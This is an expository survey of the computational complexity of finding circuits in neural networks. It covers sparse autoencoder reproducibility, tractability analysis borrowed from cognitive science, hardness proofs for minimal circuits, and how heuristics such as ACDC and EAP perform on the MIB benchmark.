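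Two autoencoders for the small language model Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of their features. For two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, so a single run can miss interpretable features that appear in another. One feature without a close counterpart responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty shared more features than those with TopK.

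Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the shape of the loss function, which has many local optima. This doesn't settle whether some runs end at worse solutions than others or whether many solutions are equally good. In the first case the problem is computational, and a better training algorithm could solve it. They found that longer training increased the overlap, which suggests that unfinished optimization is part of the cause. A direct test would compare the losses of different runs and check whether a longer search with the same dictionary finds better codes.

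If several solutions are equally good, more computation won't help choose between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of two features that always occur together, which reconstruction alone can't reliably separate. A similar problem arises if activations in some plane point in every direction equally often, because rotating the atoms in that plane doesn't change the average error.

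*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such non-uniqueness in trained autoencoders. Features that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little individual effect, but they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear and that each run divided differently. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies autoencoders to networks that solve physical equations, likewise interprets low agreement between seeds (an average cosine similarity of about 0.35) as different but equally valid decompositions. So when only 30% of an autoencoder's features overlap between seeds, the other 70% aren't necessarily noise.

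A third possibility is that the activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle. If only one atom may be active, ten evenly spaced atoms leave up to 9.5% of the squared length unexplained, and twenty leave up to 2.4%. Even a perfect solution to the dictionary learning problem would divide the circle into pieces, and the network need not use any of them as a unit. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) attributes the splitting of concepts in image models to another assumption, that features occur independently. A better search can't correct a wrong assumption of this kind, and agreement between seeds can't rule one out, since every run could make the same mistake.

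The choice of dictionary affects which circuit is found, even if the search that follows is perfect. Two researchers who train their dictionaries with different random seeds could each find a minimum-size circuit for the same behavior, and the two circuits might share few features.

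## Tractability analysis in cognitive science and its use for neural networks

Adolfi and colleagues took their method from cognitive science, where researchers developed it to test theories of the human mind. A theorist writes down the function that people supposedly compute, checks whether any fast algorithm could compute it, and revises the theory if none could.

The method builds on the work of the vision scientist David Marr, who described information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level specifies which function a system computes and why, the algorithmic level gives the steps for computing it, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. For a pocket calculator, the three levels could be addition, the rule for carrying digits, and the electronics.

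Van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, examined the idea that computational tractability limits what human minds can do, because brains have limited resources. If this is true, theorists can reject some computational-level theories before running experiments.

### Locating the source of hardness

The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that people decide what to believe by making their beliefs as coherent as possible. In his theory, a person should accept both or neither of two claims that fit together, and exactly one of two claims that conflict. The corresponding function takes a network of these constraints and returns a choice of claims to accept that satisfies as many constraints as possible.

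Computing this function is NP-hard. When all the constraints are conflicts, it amounts to splitting the vertices of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, which is known to be NP-hard.

Parameterized complexity can show what makes a problem hard. Suppose a network has thousands of claims but only five conflicts. At most ten claims are involved in a conflict, so an algorithm can try all 1,024 ways of accepting or rejecting those ten. For each way, deciding which other claims to accept is a minimum-cut problem, because the remaining constraints all link claims that fit together, and minimum cut can be solved in polynomial time. The problem is therefore FPT in the number of conflicts, and a large number of claims alone does not make it hard. A theorist could revise the theory to cover only networks with few conflicts, and then test whether people cope well with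 many claims but badly with many conflicts.

*Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models* (van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, 2008) illustrated this kind of analysis on a theory of how people draw analogies. The 2019 handbook *Cognition and Intractability*, by van Rooij, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and Wareham, is a guide to the classical and parameterized methods.

Many cognitive scientists had equated "tractable" with "computable in polynomial time". Van Rooij argued that this standard could exclude correct theories, since people may face only inputs on which some parameter is small. She proposed fixed-parameter tractability instead. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a review chapter, describes several cases in which people handle problems that fail the polynomial-time standard but meet the fixed-parameter one. In one case of social reasoning, however, the problems people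 found harder were not the ones with higher complexity.

### Whether heuristics rescue an intractable theory

A common response to a hardness proof is that people use a heuristic. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) argue that this leaves the theory inconsistent. The heuristic gives the wrong output for the theory's function on at least some inputs. On those inputs, the function and the heuristic predict different behavior, so any observation that confirms one refutes the other.

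Four claims might form a circle in which each conflicts with its two neighbors. The most coherent choice is to accept only the first and third or only the second and fourth, which satisfies all four constraints. But people might use a heuristic in which they start with some choice and change their mind about one claim at a time, as long as this satisfies more constraints. Someone who starts by accepting only the first and second claims would satisfy two constraints and stop there, because no single change raises that number. This heuristic can explain why a person gets stuck on a less coherent choice, which Thagard's function predicts never happens.

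Van Rooij and colleagues reply to several objections:

- *The heuristic is almost always right.* If it fails on only finitely many inputs, a program could store the correct answers for those inputs in a table and use the heuristic for the rest. This would be a fast exact algorithm, which is impossible for an NP-hard function unless P = NP.
- *It is right on every input that matters in practice.* Then the theory is really about a function restricted to those inputs. The theorist still has to describe them and show that the restricted function is tractable.
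- *Its output is close to the correct one.* Suppose it always gets at most three of 100 claims wrong. A program could then try every change of up to three claims, about 167,000 in all, and keep the most coherent result. This would also be a fast exact algorithm.
- *People have a toolbox of heuristics, and one of them always works.* For coherence, a program could run them all and keep the best result, again giving a fast exact algorithm.

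The first reply is weaker than it looks, because a heuristic that fails on infinitely many inputs can still be wrong on only a tiny share of them. The third reply depends on how we measure closeness. If we instead count satisfied constraints, approximation can be easy. A program can go through the claims in any order and give each one a value that satisfies at least half of its constraints with earlier claims. The resulting assignment satisfies at least half of all constraints.

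Another defense is that people only behave *as if* they performed the calculation, which van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) discuss in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*. But if people's behavior matched an intractable function on every input, the process producing that behavior would be a fast way to compute the function, contradicting its intractability. A further defense is that evolution has already supplied suitable heuristics. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this only moves the intractability to evolution.

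Van Rooij and colleagues do not object to heuristics as such. A theorist may replace f with the function that H actually computes, which gives a consistent theory of that function. Experiments can then test whether this function describes what people do.

### Revisions that look easier

A problem can remain intractable even when people need only a "good enough" answer, though researchers often assume otherwise. Van Rooij and colleagues show this using SAT, a problem in which each clause is a group of conditions joined by OR.

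| Revised problem | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| Decide whether all clauses can be true, and be right more than half the time | No |
| Make at least λ clauses true | No |
| Decide whether all clauses can be true, with at most two variables per clause | Yes |
| Make as many clauses true as possible, with at most two variables per clause | No |
| Make at least λ clauses true, with at most two variables per clause | Yes, if λ is small |

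The first two entries need qualification. The first is correct if the chance of a right answer must exceed one half by a fixed margin, as 51% does, because repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote would then make errors rare. This argument also assumes that P = BPP. Without a fixed margin, a program can do slightly better than one half by trying one random assignment, answering "yes" if it works, and otherwise answering "yes" with a probability just under one half. For n variables, its chance of being right can exceed one half by about 2⁻ⁿ.

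The second problem is hard when λ is the total number of clauses, but trivial when λ is half that number. For any assignment, each clause is true under that assignment or its exact opposite, so one of the two makes at least half of the clauses true. Whether a relaxation helps depends on its exact terms, and van Rooij and colleagues insist that theorists prove tractability rather than rely on intuition.

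### Experiments on brains

Tractability analysis also applies to the work of scientists, who have to compute something from data. In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) asked how many experiments it would take to understand how an animal's neurons produce one behavior. He assumed nearly ideal conditions, in which the experimenter knows the complete wiring diagram, can stimulate or silence any set of neurons, can record all activity, and can tell whether the behavior occurred.

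Ramaswamy posed six questions that anyone with a comprehensive understanding should be able to answer quickly. One is which set of k neurons still produces the behavior when all the others are silenced. He calls such a set a degenerate circuit, and it corresponds to a sufficient circuit in an artificial network. Another question is which neurons belong to every such circuit. A third is how many sets of k neurons abolish the behavior when silenced, counting only sets in which every neuron is needed for that effect.

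His hardness proof for the first question is also a reduction from Clique, but it uses the timing of spikes instead of edge neurons. The network has a sensory neuron, a motor neuron, and one neuron for each vertex of the graph. Two vertex neurons are connected in both directions if the graph has an edge between their vertices. A spike from the sensory neuron makes every vertex neuron fire once. A vertex neuron fires a second time only if at least k − 1 of its neighbors have just fired. The motor neuron fires if all the vertex neurons fire at once, or if k of them fire twice.

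For k = 3, suppose the experimenter silences all but three vertex neurons. If the three form a triangle, each receives two spikes from the others and fires again, so the behavior occurs. If they form a path a–b–c, a and c receive only one spike each and do not fire again. A sufficient circuit with k + 2 neurons therefore exists exactly when the graph has a clique of size k.

Ramaswamy concludes that, unless P = NP, the six questions require exponentially many experiments in the worst case. This is too strong, because P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and because the theorem limits experiments and computation together, not experiments alone. Someone who knows the wiring and firing rules of the constructed network can answer the questions by a long calculation, without experiments.

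Ramaswamy's other argument, which doesn't depend on complexity theory, is that even testing each neuron once would take too long. For most of the animals he considered, the number of neurons exceeds the number of seconds in an average life. A person who lives for 80 years has about 2.5 billion seconds and roughly 100 billion neurons, so one experiment per second would allow only one for every 40 neurons. He proposed quasi-minimal circuits for this reason, years before Adolfi and colleagues used them for artificial networks. His binary search would need about 37 experiments for 100 billion neurons.

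In a 2020 decision letter on *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, eLife's reviewers called the issue extremely important but objected that the worst case may not be typical. They also noted that people usually define understanding a circuit as having a short description of what it computes and how. By that definition, one can understand some circuits without being able to answer any of the six questions.

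The reviewers asked for an analysis of more realistic networks, starting with a linear one. Deciding whether a smaller circuit gives the same outputs is NP-hard even for a linear network, which we can get by removing the output thresholds from the Exact Cover network used earlier for subset-minimal circuits. The reviewers had expected the questions to be answerable in polynomial time for linear networks and wrote that "otherwise, one should worry". Another suggestion was a network in which every deletion lowers performance. Adolfi and colleagues' Clique network comes close, because deleting a neuron never raises the network's final sum, and finding its smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard.

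### From brains to artificial networks

Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, formulated a similar task for natural and artificial networks. The task is to find a circuit that is enough to produce a given behavior in response to a given stimulus, using access to the network and a method of systematic experimentation. They proved that this "circuit cracking" remains intractable even with complete maps of the network and full ability to observe and perturb it, and that it is hard to approximate. They related this to a debate about whether researchers should start from a system's neural implementation or from the function it computes.

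A year later, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, addressed many researchers' expectation that artificial networks will be easy to reverse-engineer because every weight and activation can be observed and manipulated. They call this belief folklore. Some researchers hope to extract theories of language or cognition from artificial networks by reverse-engineering them.

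The 2024 paper, like the 2025 one, is about finding small sufficient circuits in MLPs, both for one input and for every input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that both queries are NP-hard, are W[1]-hard when parameterized by circuit size, and have no PTAS.

They also ruled out algorithms that always find a circuit with at most a fixed number d more neurons than the smallest one. The proof combines d + 1 copies of the hard part of a network into a larger one. If a circuit for the larger network has at most d unnecessary neurons, at least one copy contains none of them. That copy gives a minimum-size circuit for the original network, and so an answer to the original Clique problem.

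These theorems show that full access does not always make the search fast. Adolfi and colleagues also suggest that insights inside networks, if there are any, "could be just as hard to discover as those out here". That doesn't follow from two problems both being NP-hard. A researcher with full access can copy a model, reset it exactly and run the copies in parallel, and a complexity class does not measure these practical advantages. At 1,000 runs per second, a researcher could perform 2.5 billion experiments in 29 days, about as many as one per second over an 80-year human life.

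### Using several levels of explanation

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, propose that interpretability researchers combine Marr's levels of analysis. A complete explanation would describe what a model does and why, give an algorithm for it, break that algorithm into simple operations, and identify the components that carry out those operations. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) makes a similar proposal based on neuroscience.

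According to Vilas and colleagues, many studies only identify components that affect a behavior. They cite research that located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model. Later work showed that locating facts in those layers did not mean that changing the layers would edit the facts effectively. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the earlier research may have misjudged what the layers do because it lacked a step-by-step account of how the model produces the answer.

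Vilas and colleagues also warn against relying entirely on working upwards from the smallest parts. Neuroscientists who hoped that complete wiring diagrams would reveal how the brain produces cognition were disappointed, partly because neural parts rarely correspond one-to-one to cognitive operations. Vilas and colleagues add that explanations at the finest level may be computationally infeasible to find in large artificial networks, and cite the complexity results as one reason.

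Complexity analysis also supports their framework because a hypothesis from a higher level can replace a search with a check. If a theory of the task predicts which ten neurons matter, a researcher can test that set on a list of inputs instead of searching through all sets of ten. A successful test doesn't show that the circuit is the smallest or the only one. If the prediction fails, the researcher needs a new hypothesis, and no theorem guarantees that one will be easy to find.

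### Revising the query for a small circuit

To apply this method to circuits, a researcher starts with the problem of finding the fewest neurons that reproduce an output. After proving that this problem is computationally hard, the researcher tries weaker or narrower queries and asks what each answer could still be used for.

| Query | Difficulty | What the researcher gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest neurons | NP-hard | Nothing |
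| At most d neurons more than the minimum | NP-hard | The very shortest description |
| Fewest neurons, with one hidden layer and one output neuron | In P | Deeper networks |
| Fewest MLP blocks in the smallest GPT-2 model | At most 4,096 circuits to test | Any explanation of what happens inside a block |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | About log₂ n tests for n neurons | Any guarantee that the circuit is small |

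As with SAT, settling for a nearly optimal answer does not make the problem tractable. A quasi-minimal circuit has one component that is known to break the circuit if removed. This is enough for a researcher looking for a place to intervene, but not for one who wants a short description.

Revising an intractable problem means something different here than in psychology. If people never computed the most coherent set of beliefs, replacing that function with an easier one can make a psychological theory more accurate. But finding the smallest circuit is a researcher's goal, not a claim about what the network computes. A hardness proof cannot show that the goal was mistaken, and an easier query may be less useful.

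For the same reason, the argument against heuristics only partly applies. An interpretability tool doesn't have to give the right answer on every network, as long as its users can tell when it has failed. They can quickly check whether a circuit is sufficient for a given input, but unless P = NP, they can't always quickly check whether it is the smallest. A researcher who uses greedy deletion should therefore report what greedy deletion guarantees, and not call the result a minimum-size circuit.

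### How much time is available

The tractable cognition thesis is plausible because people must repeatedly respond to new inputs within seconds. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can often spend months on a single model. At 1,000 tests per second, the 680 million tests that repeated greedy deletion might need on the smallest GPT-2 model would take about eight days, which is acceptable for a research project but too slow for human cognition.

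More time helps much less when the number of tests doubles with each added neuron. At the same speed, a computer can try every circuit in a network of about 10 neurons in a second, and in a network of 32 neurons in three months.

An intractability proof is weaker evidence against a research plan than against a theory of the mind, because the researcher needs an answer for one network, while a theory of a mental capacity has to explain how people handle every input it covers. The two cases become more alike if a tool must explain each output of a deployed model before anyone acts on that output, since the tool would then also have to handle new inputs in real time.

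## Why circuit-finding heuristics work when the general problem is hard

Researchers find circuits in language models with billions of parameters, although finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard. Most score components or delete them one at a time and use whatever circuit results, rather than comparing all possible sets of components.

### How the heuristics avoid a search

Most of these programs treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks and whose edges carry information between them. The researcher supplies pairs of inputs, one clean and one corrupted. In indirect object identification (IOI), a much-studied task, the clean input might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted input might contain a different name. To remove an edge, the program replaces the edge's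 value on the clean input with its value on the corrupted input.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presents ACDC, a form of greedy deletion. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes, the program works backwards from the output, removes each edge in turn and measures how much the model's predictions change, usually with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the change is smaller than a threshold τ that the user chooses, the edge stays out. This takes at least one run per edge, and the runs must be sequential because each depends on the earlier deletions.

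*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applied ACDC to Pythia-70m, a small language model with 1,324 edges and so about 10³⁹⁸ possible circuits. With τ = 0.00158, ACDC kept 32.9% of the edges. Each of the roughly 888 deletions could have added almost τ to the divergence, for a total of up to 1.4, but the final divergence was 0.24.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of removing each edge. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the corrupted and clean values by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that edge's value. According to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), this takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the edges together. EAP then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

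EAP's estimates are exact when effects add up. In the small network from the first section, A, B and C add 3, 2 and 2 to the final sum, and the same method applied to neurons gives them these scores. But EAP can miss components that can substitute for each other. Suppose neurons D and E both equal 1, and the next layer computes min(1, D + E). Lowering either one slightly has no effect, so both get a score of zero, even though removing both changes the result.

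A variant called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. If D and E rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each is 1 until they reach 1/2 and 0 after that, so each gets a score of 1/2. The amount of computation grows with the number of points, often five, and not with the number of edges.

Averaging doesn't help with the earlier networks built from a hexagon and from two separate triangles, which showed the limits of testing neurons one at a time. EAP-IG gives every vertex neuron the same score in both networks, and does the same for the edge neurons. A program that picks three vertex neurons at random from the two triangles has only a one-in-ten chance of picking a triangle.

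Learned masks take combinations into account. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of its clean value it keeps. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together to minimize

(change in the model's output) + λ · (sum of the mask values),

where a larger λ favors smaller circuits. At the end, the program rounds each number to 0 or 1. This method has worked on models as large as CodeLlama-13B, but gradient descent can get stuck in a local optimum, and each circuit size usually needs its own training run. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead pick a random circuit size at every training step, so that a single run ranks all the components. Training separate masks for a range of sizes cost about 50 times as much in their experiments.

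Attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, are built from a simplified version of the model, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP's output using sparse features. For one prompt, it then holds the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The contributions to any one feature therefore add up, as they do in a network with one hidden layer, so the program can calculate all these effects without a search. However, the graph describes only one prompt, and the transcoders only approximate the original MLPs. The graph can also have so many nodes that researchers must prune or group them before they can understand it.

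*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* presents CircuitLasso, which records activations during ordinary runs, without removing any part of the model, and fits a linear formula that predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components. A penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients makes most of them zero, and the nonzero ones become the circuit's edges. Finding the fewest possible predictors is a sparse coding problem and therefore NP-hard in general, but the penalized problem is convex, so any local optimum is global.

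The drawback is that a component can predict another without influencing it, for example when both depend on a third that the analysis leaves out. On a benchmark of 16 artificial cases and the IOI task, CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP and EAP-IG, and faster. According to the paper's formulas, for a model with 12 transformer blocks, 24 recorded locations and a numerical error of 0.0001, CircuitLasso should take less computation on texts longer than about 32 tokens, as long as the number of tokens is well below the number of neurons per location.

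| Method | Runs of the model | Treatment of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | At least one per edge, in sequence | Tests each edge after the earlier deletions |
| EAP | Two forward, one backward | Scores each edge separately |
| EAP-IG | A few times as many as EAP | Scores each edge separately |
| Learned masks | Often thousands of training steps | Adjusts all edges together |
| Attribution graph | A few per prompt, after training transcoders | Adds up direct effects |
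| CircuitLasso | One forward pass per input, then regression | Fits all earlier components together |

### Results on a shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared many of these methods on the same tasks and models. Each method had to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. The benchmark scores a circuit C by

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

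where m is the average gap between the model's scores for the clean and corrupted answers, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every edge removed. A circuit with f = 0 recovers none of the network's behavior by this measure, and one with f = 1 has the same average gap as the network. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1 over all circuit sizes, so 0 is the best score.

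| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact effect of removing each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

The dashes mark cases that needed too much time or memory. The exact method did badly on Qwen-2.5, perhaps because it takes so much computation that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. They also point out that the effects of removing edges separately may not predict the effect of removing them together.

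One test of the circuit-finding methods used a model trained to carry out IOI with a known circuit. The best method, a version of EAP-IG, ranked an edge in that circuit above an edge outside it 81% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores.

By September 2026, Arora and colleagues' method led the benchmark's public ranking with an average score of 5.6, and the runner-up scored 1.95. This ranking uses a different measure, the area under f, where higher is better. A circuit that matched the network's behavior exactly at every size would score 1. Circuits can score higher by exaggerating the gap between the two answers, for instance by leaving out components that favor the wrong one. If f averages 5.6, its average distance from 1 is at least 4.6, so these circuits would do far worse than random ones by CMD.

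A high score on this ranking therefore means a method is good at finding components that promote the right answer. Arora and colleagues themselves criticize the measure because f has no upper limit and large circuits dominate the area. They propose measuring how often the right answer still beats the corrupted one, with more weight on small circuits. By that measure, their method is ahead of integrated gradients for some types of component and close behind for others.

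### An easier problem than finding the smallest circuit

Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which have at least one component known to be essential. Since ACDC runs in polynomial time, they don't expect it to solve the problems they proved hard. They say this also explains why its circuits can be larger than necessary, fail on other inputs, and vary with the task and the settings.

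The heuristics' success doesn't contradict the hardness proofs. The MIB benchmark doesn't require methods to find the smallest circuit, and Mueller and colleagues note that the best achievable score is hard to know for a realistic network. A method can therefore rank first on the benchmark without finding a minimum-size circuit.

But quasi-minimality doesn't explain why the circuits are small. A whole network can be quasi-minimal, yet ACDC removed two thirds of the edges in Pythia-70m. A single pass of greedy deletion may not even produce a quasi-minimal circuit, and EAP doesn't guarantee one either, because it never tests whether removing an edge breaks the circuit. Something about the networks or the tests must also make the task easier.

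### Helpful structure in trained networks

The benchmark scores are evidence that trained networks have structure that helps heuristics find circuits. A method would get a CMD of about 0.75 if its circuits recovered none of the gap with half of the edges and all of it only with every edge. Random circuits score close to this. EAP-IG scores 0.01 on IOI in Llama-3.1, which is possible only if its circuit with a tenth of the edges recovers at least 80% of the gap. Small circuits that pass this test therefore exist, and scoring edges separately is enough to find them.

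Arora and colleagues found another sign of structure when they trained masks separately for different circuit sizes. The smaller circuits were almost entirely contained in the larger ones. Good circuits of different sizes need not be nested, but when they are, a single ranking of components can describe them all. Several of the stronger methods also produced similar rankings. The weaker gradient methods' rankings differed from these mostly on MLP blocks and were similar on attention heads.

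Other evidence is less favorable to EAP-IG. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared it with ACDC at the circuit sizes ACDC chose. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%. The paper notes that the edges that score highest individually may not connect to form a working circuit. The MIB scores can hide this problem because they average over many circuit sizes, up to the whole network, and measure the gap between two answers instead of accuracy.

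Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say that the evidence so far "speaks against this". They cite Shi and colleagues (2024), among others, as evidence that heuristics return non-minimal circuits and perform unevenly across tasks. But a heuristic can also fail on a network whose circuits are easy to find. The benchmark results suggest that the structure helps in finding good circuits, but it is unknown whether it also helps in finding the smallest ones.

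Researchers can also train models to have structure that makes circuits easier to find. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training, which leaves most weights at zero, among the methods for making models interpretable by design. Sparse connections make the search tractable only when the circuit is small too, so weight-sparse training would help most if it also made circuits smaller.

### Tests based on averages

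A circuit can get a perfect score without matching the network's answers. Suppose the full network has a gap of 3 between the right and wrong answers on every input, and the empty circuit has a gap of 0. If a circuit has a gap of 9 on half of the inputs and −3 on the other half, its average gap is also 3, so its score is f = 1 even though it gives the wrong answer on half of the inputs.

How much a circuit has to account for also depends on how the test fills in missing values. In MIB, the removed edges carry values from a corrupted input that usually closely resembles the clean one. The circuit only has to account for the difference between the two inputs, because the removed edges still supply what the inputs share. In IOI, for example, those edges can still carry the information that the sentence is about a store and an apple.

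Methods also do better when their search uses the same kind of replacement as the test. For IOI in GPT-2, the test used values from the corrupted input. EAP's CMD, where lower is better, was 0.03 when its search also used those values and 0.29 when it used average values. A good score therefore partly reflects how well the search matches the test.

Circuits do less well under stricter tests. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behavior, and few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient all at once. They attribute this partly to backup pathways. In the image classifiers that Hadad and colleagues tested, most circuits that passed a check on three images failed on some input close to those images.

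Lenient tests make a heuristic look more successful than it is, which can account for some of the high scores. But they don't necessarily make the search easy. Finding a circuit can stay NP-hard even when the circuit is allowed some errors, so a heuristic still needs some way to find one that passes.

### Many circuits that pass

A search is easier if many circuits are acceptable. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the acceptable circuits in networks small enough for them to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

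Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. Méloux and colleagues found an average of about 536 consistent ways per circuit to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron. When they increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. These are underestimates, because the researchers left out the larger circuits to save time. None of the networks had exactly one explanation of this kind. Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

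They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Combining any of these with all of the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many.

Whether a random search is practical depends on the share of candidates that pass, not on how many pass. The XOR network has 85 solutions, but its 18 connections have 262,144 subsets (some of which differ only in connections that lead nowhere). In the language models in MIB, random circuits with half of the edges recovered almost nothing, so the share is probably tiny there.

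Many solutions can still help a heuristic that searches in the right area. If two edges do the same job, a method will still find a good circuit even if errors in the scores make it rank them in the wrong order. But which circuit it finds would then depend on small, incidental differences.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of inputs, like the result of an opinion poll. They studied EAP, EAP-IG and related methods on GPT-2 and two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters. In one experiment they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original one and ran the whole procedure on each. In others they reworded the prompts, changed the corrupted inputs or changed the method's settings. Nearly all these changes produced very different circuits.

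They measured the similarity of two circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in at least one. For example, two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have a similarity of 50/150, or one third. Some of the variation comes from the model itself, because the exact effect of removing an edge differs greatly between inputs for the same task. Gradient methods add further errors. A tiny change in an edge's score can then move it across the cutoff and change whether the edge is kept.

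Low similarity between the circuits could mean that many circuits are equally good, or that noisy scores lead the method to worse ones. A researcher can find out which by testing all the circuits on the same new inputs. If they do equally well, the choice between them hardly matters to someone who only needs a working circuit, but they may still suggest different mechanisms for how the network produces its answer.

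### Whether the worst case is a lower bound

An algorithm's worst-case running time is an upper bound on how long it takes on real networks. If it needs at most T(n) steps on the hardest network of size n, it needs at most T(n) steps on every trained network of that size. Adolfi and colleagues write that experiments suggest worst-case analysis captures "a lower bound on real-world complexity", which is backwards if taken literally.

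A weaker version of the claim is more plausible, namely that the general real-world task is at least as hard as the formal one. Researchers often also want to know what each component does and whether the circuit works on new inputs. Transformers also contain MLPs, so an algorithm for all transformers must handle the hard MLPs too. But neither point shows how hard the formal query is for a particular trained network.

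NP-hardness concerns an infinite family of networks of increasing size, so finding circuits could still be easy in every network anyone trains. For example, suppose the smallest circuit in every trained network consisted of the components with the largest individual effects. EAP-style ranking would then find the smallest circuit whenever its scores were accurate, and the hard networks would be ones that training never produces.

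Hard networks still matter if somebody might build one on purpose. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, people can construct networks whose inner workings no efficient method can uncover.

### What SAT solvers suggest

SAT was the first problem shown to be NP-complete, yet modern solvers often handle formulas from hardware and software verification with hundreds of thousands of variables. They choose a value for one variable, work out what follows, and continue until they reach a contradiction. They then add a condition that rules out the combination of choices that caused it. This works well when each contradiction has a simple cause, because one added condition then eliminates a large part of the search.

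The same solvers can fail on much smaller formulas, so size alone doesn't predict whether an instance is hard. One famous formula encodes the claim that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with at most one pigeon in each. The claim is obviously false and the formula has only 420 variables, but standard solvers construct a kind of proof whose length grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest using SAT solvers to find circuits for known inputs, but translating the problem into SAT may produce an enormous formula. GPT-2 Small has about 117 million parameters. If each multiplication took just 100 logical conditions, the formula for a single token would have more than 11 billion conditions. It is more realistic to start with networks of a few hundred neurons.

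SAT solvers often work well in practice even though SAT is NP-complete, but their success is stronger than that of circuit heuristics because their answers can be checked. Anyone can quickly check a solution, and when none exists, the solver can produce a proof of that, though it may be long. ACDC and EAP-IG return a circuit without any evidence that no smaller one exists. To match SAT solvers, an exact circuit-finding method would have to regularly finish on trained networks and prove that its circuit is the smallest.

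### How hard typical networks are

How hard the problem is for a typical network, rather than the worst one, depends on what counts as typical. One option is to build networks from random graphs, using the translation from Clique. In a graph with 1,000 vertices where a coin flip decides whether each pair is joined, the largest clique usually has 15 vertices. A greedy program that keeps adding vertices joined to all those already chosen usually stops at about 10. As the graph grows, the largest clique becomes about twice as large as the greedy one, and no known polynomial-time algorithm reliably does much better than greedy.

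For networks built this way, finding the smallest circuit therefore seems hard even in typical cases, though nobody has proved it. It is easier than in the worst case because the largest clique has only about 2 log₂ n vertices. An exhaustive search can ignore larger sets, so its running time grows more slowly than an exponential, though still faster than any polynomial.

Trained networks come from a different distribution, which depends on the data, the architecture and the training procedure. There is no reason to expect random graphs to resemble them, so neither the difficulty nor the relative mildness of this example necessarily carries over. To prove a theorem about typical trained networks, researchers would have to describe what training produces, which they can currently do only for simple cases.

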